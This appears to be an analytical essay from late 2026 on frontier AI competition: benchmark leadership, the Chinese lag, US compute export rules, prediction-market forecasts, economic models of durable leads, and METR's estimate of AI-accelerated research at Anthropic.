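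Google had the chips, money and staff throughout 2026, yet it dropped out of contention in the spring because it had no recent large model on sale. In August Axios wrote that Google's position looked shaky after setbacks with Gemini and the loss of several leading researchers, including its chief scientist. Within three months Google had two models at the frontier, and the second, Gemini 4 Carbon, briefly led the Intelligence Index. The departures did no obvious immediate harm, but they could still do some later, since much of the work on Gemini 4 must have happened before those researchers left.

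Anthropic is the best evidence that a leader does not need the most computing power. Its cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025. taekim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI used the difference as a selling point with investors. Anthropic has nonetheless led both the ECI and the Intelligence Index. In July, scaling01 calculated that Anthropic's best models had been gaining 18.1 ECI points a year, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI's.

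Anthropic was short of compute only in relative terms. It probably had more than any developer except OpenAI and Google, and the shortage hurt it mainly when it had too many customers to serve. A company with two fifths of the leader's budget can win if it spends the money well, but that doesn't mean a company with a tenth of the leader's budget can.

### How far behind the followers are

Chinese models have trailed American ones on the ECI by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Kimi K3 was about five months behind when it was released in July 2026. Epoch AI also reports that the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight points since January 2026.

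A lag of four months looks too short. Eight points is about seven months of progress at the frontier's usual pace, and the scores of individual models also suggest a longer lag. Kimi K2.5 came out 5.7 months after GPT-5, the first leading model to outscore it, and Kimi K2.6 came out five months after Gemini 3 Pro. Five or six months seems a safer estimate for the first half of 2026.

Government testers report broadly similar figures. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models from four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025, it had estimated a gap of six to ten months. The US government's testing centre put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind in April 2026, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

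All these estimates of the lag may be too short if developers train for public benchmarks, which is harder to do when the questions are secret. In the spring of 2026, open models were roughly four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Part of that difference may arise because testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, and a badly configured server can lower a model's score.

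Kimi K3's results fit the same pattern. scaling01 pointed out that Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks contained no serious mathematics tests. On FrontierMath, whose problems are mostly unpublished, K3 scored lower than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. British and American government testers found K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models at cyberattack tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi estimated that K3 was at least four months behind overall and probably six, and that Moonshot's post-training was closer to the frontier than its pre-training.

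Others thought the gap had almost closed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report called *China has caught up in frontier AI*, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was then third on the Intelligence Index and first on Arena's coding leaderboard. At the end of July, Business Standard's *China's AI advance creates 'death zone' for rival US model makers* reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max appeared to match or beat Claude Fable 5. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3%, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

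The 3% figure compares scores on one benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 81.1 and Anthropic's model got 83.4. If the scores are shares of correct answers, DeepSeek's model made about 14% more mistakes than Anthropic's. The figure also doesn't measure how many months it would take to close the gap.

The Intelligence Index result was stronger evidence, but it partly reflected timing. scaling01 argued in July that nobody would be talking about China catching up if Anthropic and OpenAI had already released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. Both companies released those models within seven weeks. By mid-September K3 had fallen from third to ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). On 23 October the top models on the ECI scored 169, about 12 points above K3.

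Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro the next day, but it did not get as close to the leader as K3 had in July, when K3 was four points behind on the Intelligence Index. In late November K3.1 Pro had 47 points and Claude Fable 5.2 had 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Changes to the index account for some of the difference, because Chinese models do worse on some of the tests that Artificial Analysis has added. Tom's Hardware also reported that users seemed to like Alibaba's Qwen4-Max less than earlier Qwen models, and estimated that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months.

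### What the chip controls could change

Chinese developers have long rented Nvidia chips in other countries that they could not legally import. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires data centres outside the United States to get a licence before they rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Operators that already do so must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. The threshold is roughly 750 H100s, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would take about seven months to train a model the size of Kimi K2.5, with no computing power left for experiments.

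The rule threatens some companies much more than others. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while other developers combine Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that if the company lost all its overseas computing, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more. Kimi K4 might then not arrive until around mid-2027. Z.ai's GLM-5.5, planned for November, could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

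A longer wait between releases increases the lag. If Moonshot releases a model five months behind the frontier and doesn't replace it for a year, Moonshot will be 17 months behind just before the replacement arrives, unless smaller updates close some of the gap.

Huawei's chips are the obvious substitute, and Z.ai and DeepSeek are already building systems with them. But Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs two quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200, according to figures in Tom's Hardware. China can use more chips to make up for slower ones, but Triolo said its industry was still struggling to supply enough computing for training. He called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

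These forecasts of delay are uncertain. They come mostly from anonymous sources, and the US government will consider licences case by case. Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe and has reportedly begun to distil Google's and Meta's models now that OpenAI and Anthropic have made theirs harder to copy. The rule is two weeks old, so no model released so far can show its full effect.

### Who has led, who could and who probably couldn't

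A developer counts here as a recent leader if it held or shared first place on the ECI, the Intelligence Index or Arena's text leaderboard in the 12 months to 5 December 2026. To count as able to lead within a year, any other developer must meet three conditions:

- It released a model in 2026 that was within about eight ECI points of the leader, or similarly close on the Intelligence Index.
- It had at least about a third as much computing power as OpenAI at the end of 2025.
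- It has revenue or a parent company that can pay for rapid expansion.

The limits are rough estimates based on past changes of leader on the ECI. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was about eight points behind OpenAI's o1 in February 2025, and Google took the lead the next month with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic led twice in 2024 with about 40% of OpenAI's computing budget. No developer has taken the lead from a much weaker position than these.

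| Group | Developers |
|---|---|
| Led recently | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Could lead within a year | Meta, xAI |
| Would need a break in the pattern | Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek, Mistral, Moonshot, Thinking Machines, Z.ai |

xAI only just qualifies for the middle group. It had about 35% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 and has since rented much of its capacity to rivals. Meta is a safer choice because it has more chips and has improved faster, but neither company has yet shown that it can beat the three leaders on a broad test of capability.

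Moonshot is the hardest developer to place. Kimi K3 was close enough to meet the first condition, and Moonshot would count as a recent leader if the rule included Arena's coding leaderboard. But Moonshot fails on computing power. Nobody has published a good estimate of its total, but The Information reported that it recently scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. A deal that size was large enough to be news for Moonshot, but it equals 0.3% of what OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026.

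Alibaba has a rich parent business and was about eight points behind in mid-2026, right at the limit, but it too depends on overseas chips. Amazon has the money to compete and runs some of the world's largest data centres, but it has not released a model near the front. If it did, it could move into the middle group faster than any of the Chinese companies, because it would not have to obtain the chips first.

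## If several developers could lead, are their chances equal?

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI probably have the resources to lead within a year, but that doesn't mean each has a one-in-five chance. A race is open if several contenders could win, even if some are more likely to win than others.

### Why uncertainty doesn't make the odds equal

The step from "any of them could win" to "they all have the same chance" relies on the principle of indifference, which the economist John Maynard Keynes named in 1921. Under this principle, you give each of *n* outcomes a probability of 1/*n* if you have no reason to expect any one more than another. This works well for a die because its six faces are alike in every way that could affect the roll.

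The developers that could lead frontier AI do not all have the same chance of doing so. Google's models held first and second place on Arena's text leaderboard in the week of 9 to 15 November 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), while Mistral had no model in the top ten. These rankings are far too weak as evidence to predict who will lead next month, but they are enough to conclude that Google has a better chance than Mistral.

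The principle of indifference also gives different answers depending on how you list the options. Suppose a question has six options: Google, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, "a Chinese organisation" and "another organisation". The Chinese companies get a combined 17% chance. If you list Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai separately, there are ten options and the Chinese companies get 50%, although nothing about them has changed.

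Equal odds can still be a reasonable starting point before anyone has looked at the evidence. In Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2026), volunteers on a public forecasting site predicted who would top Arena's text leaderboard on 29 May. The question opened on 11 February, and its recorded changes imply that each of the five options started at 20%. A day later the forecasters were still unsure who would win, but they gave the options unequal chances: 34% for Anthropic, 29.5% for Google, 22% for xAI, and 7.25% each for OpenAI and "another organisation".

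### The effective number of contenders

It helps to have a single number for how open a race is. Counting everyone with some chance of winning doesn't work, because a company with a 1% chance would count as much as the favourite. The effective number of contenders solves this by squaring each contender's probability *p*, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the total:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

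With four equally likely contenders, each squared probability is 1/16, the squares add up to 1/4, and N, which is 1 divided by that sum, is 4. If one contender is certain to win, N is 1. For odds between those extremes, N is the number of equally likely contenders that would make the outcome just as uncertain.

In January 2026 the crowd in another Good Judgment Open question gave these chances of leading Arena's text leaderboard on 13 November:

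| Option | Chance | Chance squared |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 41% | 0.1681 |
| OpenAI | 20% | 0.0400 |
| xAI | 14% | 0.0196 |
| Anthropic | 13% | 0.0169 |
| A Chinese organisation | 10% | 0.0100 |
| Another organisation | 2% | 0.0004 |
| Total | 100% | 0.2550 |

Dividing 1 by 0.2550 gives an effective number of 3.9, so the six options were about as uncertain as four equal ones, although no company had exactly a 25% chance. This number depends much less on how you list the options than indifference does. Splitting the Chinese 10% equally among five companies raises it only from 3.9 to 4.0.

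### Does a longer horizon make the race more open?

The race had looked less open a month earlier, in December 2025, when the Good Judgment Open crowd gave Google a 52% chance of leading on 22 May 2026, OpenAI 20% and Anthropic 13%. Those odds give an effective number of 3.0 developers.

Most of the increase to 3.9 came from forecasters changing their minds between December and January, perhaps because OpenAI had released GPT-5.2. The January forecast also looked ten months ahead and the December one only five, but that doesn't explain most of the difference. The November question has a record of how its odds changed over the month, and working backwards from it puts Google at 53% and OpenAI at only 9% in December. Those odds also have an effective number of 3.0, despite the longer horizon.

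The February question supports the same conclusion. It had a horizon of only three and a half months and an effective number of 3.8, though it had just opened and the odds may not have settled.

The horizon does matter when the forecasts date from the same day. Prediction markets sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 57 cents implies a chance of about 57%. Prices on 24 March 2026 implied a 97% chance that Anthropic would lead Arena at the end of that month, 57% at the end of June and 48% at the end of December, according to PredictMarketCap (2026), a site that follows these markets. Anthropic's chance fell by 40 points between the March and June forecasts, but by only nine between June and December. Even nine months ahead, traders thought Anthropic was nearly as likely to lead as all its rivals combined.

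Arena's record of leaders shows a similar contrast between short and long horizons. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) lists the companies in first place at the end of each month from August 2025 to October 2026, as settled on the exchange Polymarket. Google led until January, Anthropic from February to September, and Google again in October. The leader was still first a month later in 12 of 14 cases, but six months later in only two of nine. The record includes only two changes of leader, so the exact proportions mean little, but they suggest that the current leader is a good guide to who will lead next month, though not to who will lead in six months.

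### How the forecasts turned out

Anthropic almost certainly led on 22 May 2026. It led at the end of both April and May, and around 20 May traders gave it a 96% chance of finishing the month first, according to Struct. In December the crowd had given it a 13% chance, less than the 17% it would have had if all six options were equally likely.

Google led on 13 November, the date of the other forecast. The crowd had made it the favourite in January, with 41%.

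The crowd did worse than equal odds once and better once. If the two results are independent, its forecasts gave this pair of winners a probability of 5.2% (0.128 × 0.41), while equal odds would have given 2.8%. The first probability is less than twice the second, which is very weak evidence that the crowd knew anything useful.

Polymarket's traders were more confident than the crowd and made the same mistake. Kubinec (2025) reported in *Prediction markets* that they gave Google a 74% chance of leading at the end of March 2026 and a 65% chance at the end of June. Anthropic led on both dates. These two forecasts and the crowd's forecast for May all failed because Anthropic took the lead in February and kept it until the autumn, so it would be unfair to count them as three separate failures.

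The year-end market on Kalshi, another exchange, has changed favourites. Its contracts pay out on which company tops Arena's text leaderboard on 31 December 2026, without Arena's correction for answer style. In early February the favourite was Google's Gemini, at 48%, according to Octagon AI. By April it was Anthropic's Claude, at 51%, with Gemini at 26% and ChatGPT at 15%, according to Solflare's *Best AI at the end of 2026?*. On 14 August Claude was at 66.2%, ChatGPT at 14.5% and xAI's Grok at 9.4%, according to Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão já negocia US$8,7 milhões* (2026). That left about 10% for Google and everyone else.

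Google's low price made some sense in August, because its next large model was late. On the same day, Kalshi's traders gave Gemini 3.5 Pro only a 27% chance of coming out before the end of the month. Google then released Gemini 4, and the odds on the monthly markets shifted in its favour. *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reported that by 13 October Polymarket's traders gave Google a 70% chance of leading at the end of that month, Anthropic 23%, Meta 3.5% and OpenAI less than 1%. Google won the October market, ending Anthropic's eight-month run.

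The table compares these forecasts. The effective number is approximate for the three market forecasts because some of the smaller prices are missing.

| Forecast | Date it was for | Favourite | Effective number | Leader on that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Open, December 2025 | 22 May 2026 | Google, 52% | 3.0 | Anthropic |
| Good Judgment Open, January 2026 | 13 November 2026 | Google, 41% | 3.9 | Google |
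| Good Judgment Open, February 2026 | 29 May 2026 | Anthropic, 34% | 3.8 | Anthropic |
| Kalshi traders, April 2026 | 31 December 2026 | Anthropic, 51% | 2.8 | Still open |
| Kalshi traders, August 2026 | 31 December 2026 | Anthropic, 66% | 2.1 | Still open |
| Polymarket traders, October 2026 | 31 October 2026 | Google, 70% | 1.8 | Google |

Traders usually favoured whichever company was leading at the time, and they did so again in 2025. Kalshi's market on the end-of-2025 leader opened in November 2024, when OpenAI was first on Arena, and traders favoured ChatGPT. Grok rose to 35% for two weeks in March, around the release of Grok 3. Gemini passed 91% after Gemini 3 came out, and Google finished the year in first place.

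### How much can a few results prove?

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. One result isn't enough to test this. If Claude finishes 2026 in second place, the August price of 66% could still have been right, because a 66% favourite should lose about one time in three.

You would need about 75 independent forecasts at 66% to have a good chance of showing even that the favourites were winning more often than a coin toss would predict. Good Judgment Open's questions for May and November are six months apart, so collecting that many from them would take decades. The monthly markets would produce 75 results sooner, but those results are far from independent when one company leads for eight months.

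Prediction markets have a much better-tested record in politics than in AI. According to The Straits Times' *Prediction markets face US midterms test as election bets soar* (2026), a 2025 Vanderbilt University paper analysed nearly 2,500 markets on the 2024 American election, and such studies have generally found the prices well calibrated. That is some reason to take the AI markets seriously, although elections have dates and published polls, while a laboratory can keep its next model secret until release.

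Forecasts made just before the deadline are weak evidence of skill. Good Judgment Open also ran a question for 14 November 2025, and its crowd's final forecast gave Google, the eventual winner, a 93% chance. By then anyone could see who was in first place, and only 67 people had taken part.

Some traders may know more than the public. In December 2025, four Polymarket accounts together made more than $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a model by the 13th, according to Drew in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th. Nobody has shown that these accounts belonged to employees. If employees do trade on what they know, prices become more accurate shortly before a release, but other traders lose money.

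Informed people can also give different odds for the same race. In August, Kalshi had a market on which company would have the top coding average on 31 December on LiveBench, a benchmark that regularly changes its questions. Claude Fable 5 was two points ahead of OpenAI's best model, and traders put Anthropic's chances near 60%. A panel of eight experts gave Anthropic 35.0% and OpenAI 36.7%, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). Seven of the eight thought the market could change if OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.6 under its Codex coding brand. The panel gave the two companies nearly equal odds after weighing Anthropic's lead against OpenAI's likely next release.

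### The odds for 31 December 2026

The August prices for the end of the year are badly out of date because they predate Gemini 4. On 24 November DeFi Rate named Gemini 4 Carbon as the leader in Kalshi's December market, but had no current end-of-year price from either exchange. The nearest date with a price was 30 November, for which Polymarket's traders gave Google a 97.25% chance of leading and Anthropic 1.45%.

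Google's chance of leading on 31 December should be lower than that, because its rivals have another month to release something. In the monthly record, the leader kept first place for another month 86% of the time. Google's position is somewhat safer than average. On 24 November it had the top three models on the version of the leaderboard used to settle these contracts: Carbon with 1,539 points, Argon with 1,528 and Gemini 4 Neon with 1,523. Anthropic and OpenAI had also released new flagships that month, so a rival would probably need another new model to overtake Google before the new year. An estimate of roughly 85% to 90% for Google seems reasonable.

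If so, Claude's chance has fallen from 66% to perhaps 10% or less in under four months. Anthropic's models didn't get worse in that time. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index in November, so a market settled by that index would have a different favourite.

### Leading on a date and leading at some point before it

Only one company can win a prediction market on who leads on 31 December, so the companies' true chances add up to 100%. Their chances of leading at some point before that date can add up to much more, because several companies can lead at different times. By October 2026, for example, Anthropic and Google had each led at the end of at least one month that year.

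Adding up each company's chance of leading at least once gives the expected number of leaders. A company counts as one if it ever leads and as zero if it never does, so its average contribution equals its chance of leading. If three companies have chances of 90%, 60% and 30%, the expected number of leaders is 1.8. The sum is correct even if one company's success makes another's less likely.

Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?* opened on 30 April 2026. In May, Google was priced at 77%, OpenAI at 41%, xAI at 21%, ByteDance at 15% and Meta at 14%. Nine other companies, from Z.ai to Meituan, were each between 7% and 11%. The 14 prices add up to 250%, or 2.5 expected leaders. Anthropic was not on the list, but it was already first when the market opened, so counting it would bring the total to 3.5.

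That total is almost certainly too high. Traders had spent only $14,247 on the whole market, compared with more than $11 million on Polymarket's market for the end of May. Alibaba's price was 9% although nobody had traded its contract. Traders have little reason to correct such a price, because betting against a 9% outsider ties up 91 cents for eight months to earn 9 cents. In early May, the highest offer to buy xAI's contract was 84 cents below the lowest offer to sell it, according to Orrery's *Will xAI have a #1 AI model by December 31, 2026?*, so its displayed price of 51 cents was a poor guide to its chances.

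If you keep only Google, OpenAI, xAI and Meta and add Anthropic, the expected number falls to 2.5. Month-end results since April include two leaders, Anthropic and Google, which is close to that figure. (Another company could have led briefly in the middle of a month.)

Polymarket's monthly contracts cover any eligible model from the named company, but Kalshi's each cover a single model. In July, September and October, every model Kalshi had listed lost because first place went to a model without a contract. Traders who correctly expected Anthropic to stay ahead in September could still lose money by choosing the wrong Claude model.

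A company that already leads can win on a given date without releasing anything, so none of these markets measures exactly who will release the next leading model. Even if Google has a 90% chance of still being first on 31 December, Anthropic could be the favourite to release the model that eventually replaces Carbon.

### Why counting models gives too many contenders

Economists use almost the same calculation to measure how concentrated a market is. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is the sum of the squares of companies' market shares, in percentage points. Four equal companies have an index of 4 × 25², or 2,500, and a monopoly has an index of 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal companies. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, credits this interpretation to a 1969 work by Adelman.

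By this measure, AI can look very competitive. The index for frontier models released in 2025 is about 490, the same as if some 20 developers had equal shares. Akimitsu puts the index for the use of frontier models at about 1,150, equivalent to nearly nine equal developers. Both figures are below 1,800, the level above which American competition authorities treat a market as highly concentrated.

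The crowd's January odds for first place give 2,550 on the same scale, and its December odds give about 3,340. First place is therefore much more concentrated than the supply or use of models. (The threshold of 1,800 is meant for market shares, so it has no legal meaning for odds.)

The figures differ so much because a tally of releases counts a small, cheap model the same as the best one. A developer could release a twentieth of the year's frontier models and have almost no chance of leading. Usage is a little more informative, but many customers choose a model for its price or speed.

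### A forecast based on the companies' strengths

Early in 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch ranked five American developers on the things that should help them lead, instead of asking a crowd. Its *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* forecast the overall quality of each company's AI at the end of the year. In the table, 1 is the best rank.

| Developer | Models | Data | Computing power | Talent | Automation of research | Average |
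|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

Google had the best average across the factors, but the author predicted that Anthropic would lead, with Google and OpenAI tied for second. The author argued that talent and the automation of research matter more than the other factors. Anthropic was using its own coding tools to speed up its research, and the author expected the company that did this best to pull ahead.

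The ranking depends on how the factors are weighted. Anthropic overtakes Google only if talent and automation each count for more than 1.75 times as much as each of the other three factors. Weighting them that heavily is plausible, but so is weighting them less, and nobody has enough data to say which is right. The ranks also don't show how far apart the companies are.

The computing ranks are the easiest to question. FutureSearch put OpenAI fourth and Anthropic last because both depend on other companies' chips. Epoch AI's estimates of how much computing each company uses put OpenAI first, followed by Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. With those ranks substituted and all five factors weighted equally, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI tie with an average rank of 2.2, ahead of Meta at 3.8 and xAI at 4.6.

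This tie is the strongest argument for roughly equal odds, and it covers only three companies. It also makes sense only for a forecast made many months ahead, when nobody knows whose release will come last before the deadline. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, Google is the clear favourite to finish the year first on Arena, while Anthropic was ahead on the Intelligence Index in November. FutureSearch's average and its author's own choice could therefore both be right, each on a different ranking.

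## What could make one developer's lead last?

A lead lasts if being ahead makes it easier to stay ahead, and if that advantage grows faster than rivals can copy it. Economists have studied such races since the 1960s, mostly with patents and physical products in mind. They disagree about whether the leader or a challenger has more reason to invest in the next product.

### Do leaders try harder than followers?

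Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982) that a monopolist has a stronger incentive than a newcomer to get a new invention first. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million a year, and a new invention would let one other company compete with it. If the newcomer gets the invention, prices fall, and the monopolist earns $40 million a year and the newcomer $30 million. The monopolist would lose $60 million a year by letting the newcomer have the invention, while the newcomer would gain only $30 million, so the monopolist should outbid it. The argument holds whenever two competitors together earn less than one monopolist, which is usually the case.

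Kenneth Arrow had described an effect in the opposite direction in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Suppose the new product would earn $130 million a year and nobody would buy the old one any more. A newcomer would gain all $130 million. A monopolist with no fear of competition would gain only $30 million, because it would lose the $100 million it already earns from the old one.

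A monopolist may invest too little in research to keep its lead, even when a newcomer threatens it. Jennifer Reinganum showed this in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983). In her model, nobody knows when the invention will arrive, and the monopolist keeps earning from the old product until it does. The more research it does, the sooner those earnings are likely to end. If the invention is big enough to replace the old product completely, the monopolist invests less than its challenger and is more likely to lose.

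Arrow's effect is probably weak in frontier AI because a leader gains little by holding back a new model. The median leader on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) stayed first for about seven weeks, so waiting would add only a few weeks of sales before a rival overtook the old model. OpenAI has repeatedly replaced its own leading models. Gilbert and Newbery's argument doesn't fit AI well either, since they assume that whoever spends the most gets the invention and that a patent then keeps everyone else out. xAI used far more training compute on Grok 4 than OpenAI used on GPT-5 and got a weaker model, and no patent prevents a rival from building an equivalent of either.

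In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Drew Fudenberg, Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole showed that even a small lead can settle a race if progress is steady and each company can see how the other is doing. The follower knows that the leader will speed up whenever the follower gets close, so it gives up early to save money. It has a reason to continue if it can leapfrog the leader, either by making progress before the leader notices or by making a discovery that carries it past the leader in one step.

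An AI developer can lose its lead because it notices a challenger too late or because a follower makes a major discovery. OpenAI declared its "code red" only after Google had released Gemini 3, too late to stop Google from taking first place. A follower that made a discovery as big as reasoning models could take the lead from several months behind. Secrecy makes the leader's methods harder to copy, but it also prevents the leader from seeing a challenger in time to respond.

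Josh Lerner tested these theories on disk drives in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997). He tracked which manufacturers increased the storage density of their drives from 1971 to 1988. Companies behind the leader were the most likely to innovate, which supports Reinganum and the possibility of leapfrogging more than it supports Gilbert and Newbery. The study covers a single, much older industry, but the changes of leader in AI look similar. The big difference is that a better AI model can be much more help in designing the next one than a better disk drive was.

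### Scale, and the money that comes with it

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra found fierce competition among the leading companies in the market for large AI models, but also economies of scale and scope that could concentrate the market later. A developer pays for research and training once, however many customers it has. If a model costs $1 billion to develop, that comes to $100 per customer with ten million customers and $10 per customer with 100 million. The same model can also write code, answer legal questions and summarise medical records, so its developer can spread the cost over many industries.

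Korinek and Vipra worried that the market could tip, with a small advantage attracting customers whose money buys a larger advantage. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes part of this loop as a flywheel in which revenue pays for more compute. By his figures, OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold.

If those growth rates lasted, OpenAI would soon fall well behind Anthropic. When two companies start with equal revenue and one grows tenfold a year while the other grows 3.5-fold, the first has nearly three times as much after one year and eight times as much after two. But Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, and extra revenue takes time to turn into compute because developers have to book most of their capacity a year or more ahead. Google and Meta can also fund AI from their other businesses,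 so losing AI customers wouldn't stop them from investing. Economies of scale better explain why small companies struggle to join the leaders than why one leader would defeat the others.

### A simple model of growth and imitation

These forces can be put into a small model, as an illustration only. Let *L* be the leader's advantage in months. Each month it grows by a share *a*, because being ahead helps the leader to improve, and shrinks by a share *b*, because rivals imitate:

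L next month = L × (1 + a − b)

The table starts with a lead of two months.

| Months later | a = 10%, b = 15% | a = 15%, b = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 months | 2.0 months |
| 6 | 1.5 months | 2.7 months |
| 12 | 1.1 months | 3.6 months |
| 14 | 1.0 months | 4.0 months |
| 24 | 0.6 months | 6.5 months |

When imitation is stronger, the lead halves in about 14 months. Swapping the two values makes it double in about the same time. A modest change in either force can therefore determine whether a small lead shrinks or grows, and the difference takes about a year to become obvious.

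A lead can also persist without growing. Suppose the leader has better researchers, who add 0.1 months to the lead every month, however large it is. If feedback adds 10% to the lead each month (*a*) and imitation removes 15% (*b*), the lead settles at two months, where imitation removes as much as feedback and the researchers add together. If *a* rises to 12.5%, the lead settles at four months, even though imitation is still stronger than feedback.

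Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for AI developers, and both probably change over time. The model also leaves out luck, so it can't show a follower overtaking the leader. It is mainly useful for sorting evidence. For example, cheaper chips that make every developer faster don't raise *a*, because *a* includes only the benefit of being ahead.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The main reason to expect *a* to rise is that AI models now help to build their successors. Full recursive self-improvement would mean an AI system designing and training its own successor without people. Even short of that, a developer with a better model may get more research done, which would help it build the next model sooner.

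The best evidence comes from METR, an independent evaluator whose staff had access to internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They analysed compute, staffing and benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, after Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. thezvi quotes the main conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

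METR's best guess is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

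METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI but stresses that this share is uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists some of METR's other reservations. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But further automation could mean that the current figure underestimates future progress.

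Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of its most capable internal model said in informal polls that it made them around 12 times as productive on average, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers these answers very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and faster individuals don't speed up the whole company equally if work then waits for computing time or someone else's decision.

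METR found an acceleration of 1.4 when it measured progress using models from all developers, compared with 1.9 for Anthropic's models alone. METR offers two explanations for the gap other than Anthropic pulling away. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The comparison is also uneven, because including Anthropic's unreleased models helped raise its figure from 1.7 to 1.9, and METR presumably had no equivalent data from OpenAI or Google.

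Anthropic's released models have not pulled ahead of OpenAI's. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.3 ECI points behind GPT-5.3 Codex, and by late October Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were level at 169. If Anthropic had advanced at 1.9 times the usual frontier pace over those months and OpenAI at the usual pace, Anthropic would have been about nine points ahead. Either OpenAI sped up too, or much of Anthropic's gain was in models it had not released.

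The frontier has sped up somewhat. The top ECI score rose from about 156 in early February to 169 in late October, or roughly 18 points a year, which is about 1.3 times the pace Epoch AI measured earlier. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI adjusted its scores in the meantime, but the ratio is close to METR's figure for all developers. So far, faster research looks more like a gain shared by the leading companies than an advantage for one of them.

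### How much research AI does at each company

In September 2026, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August. The share had been close to zero at the start of the year. Ghaffary also reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude collaborated with staff on about 90% of their work and more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time.

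The 26% of work that Claude leads can't account for a doubling of speed. If Claude finished that work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Most of the gain must come from the much larger share of work in which Claude assists a person. Anthropic's staff told METR the same, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

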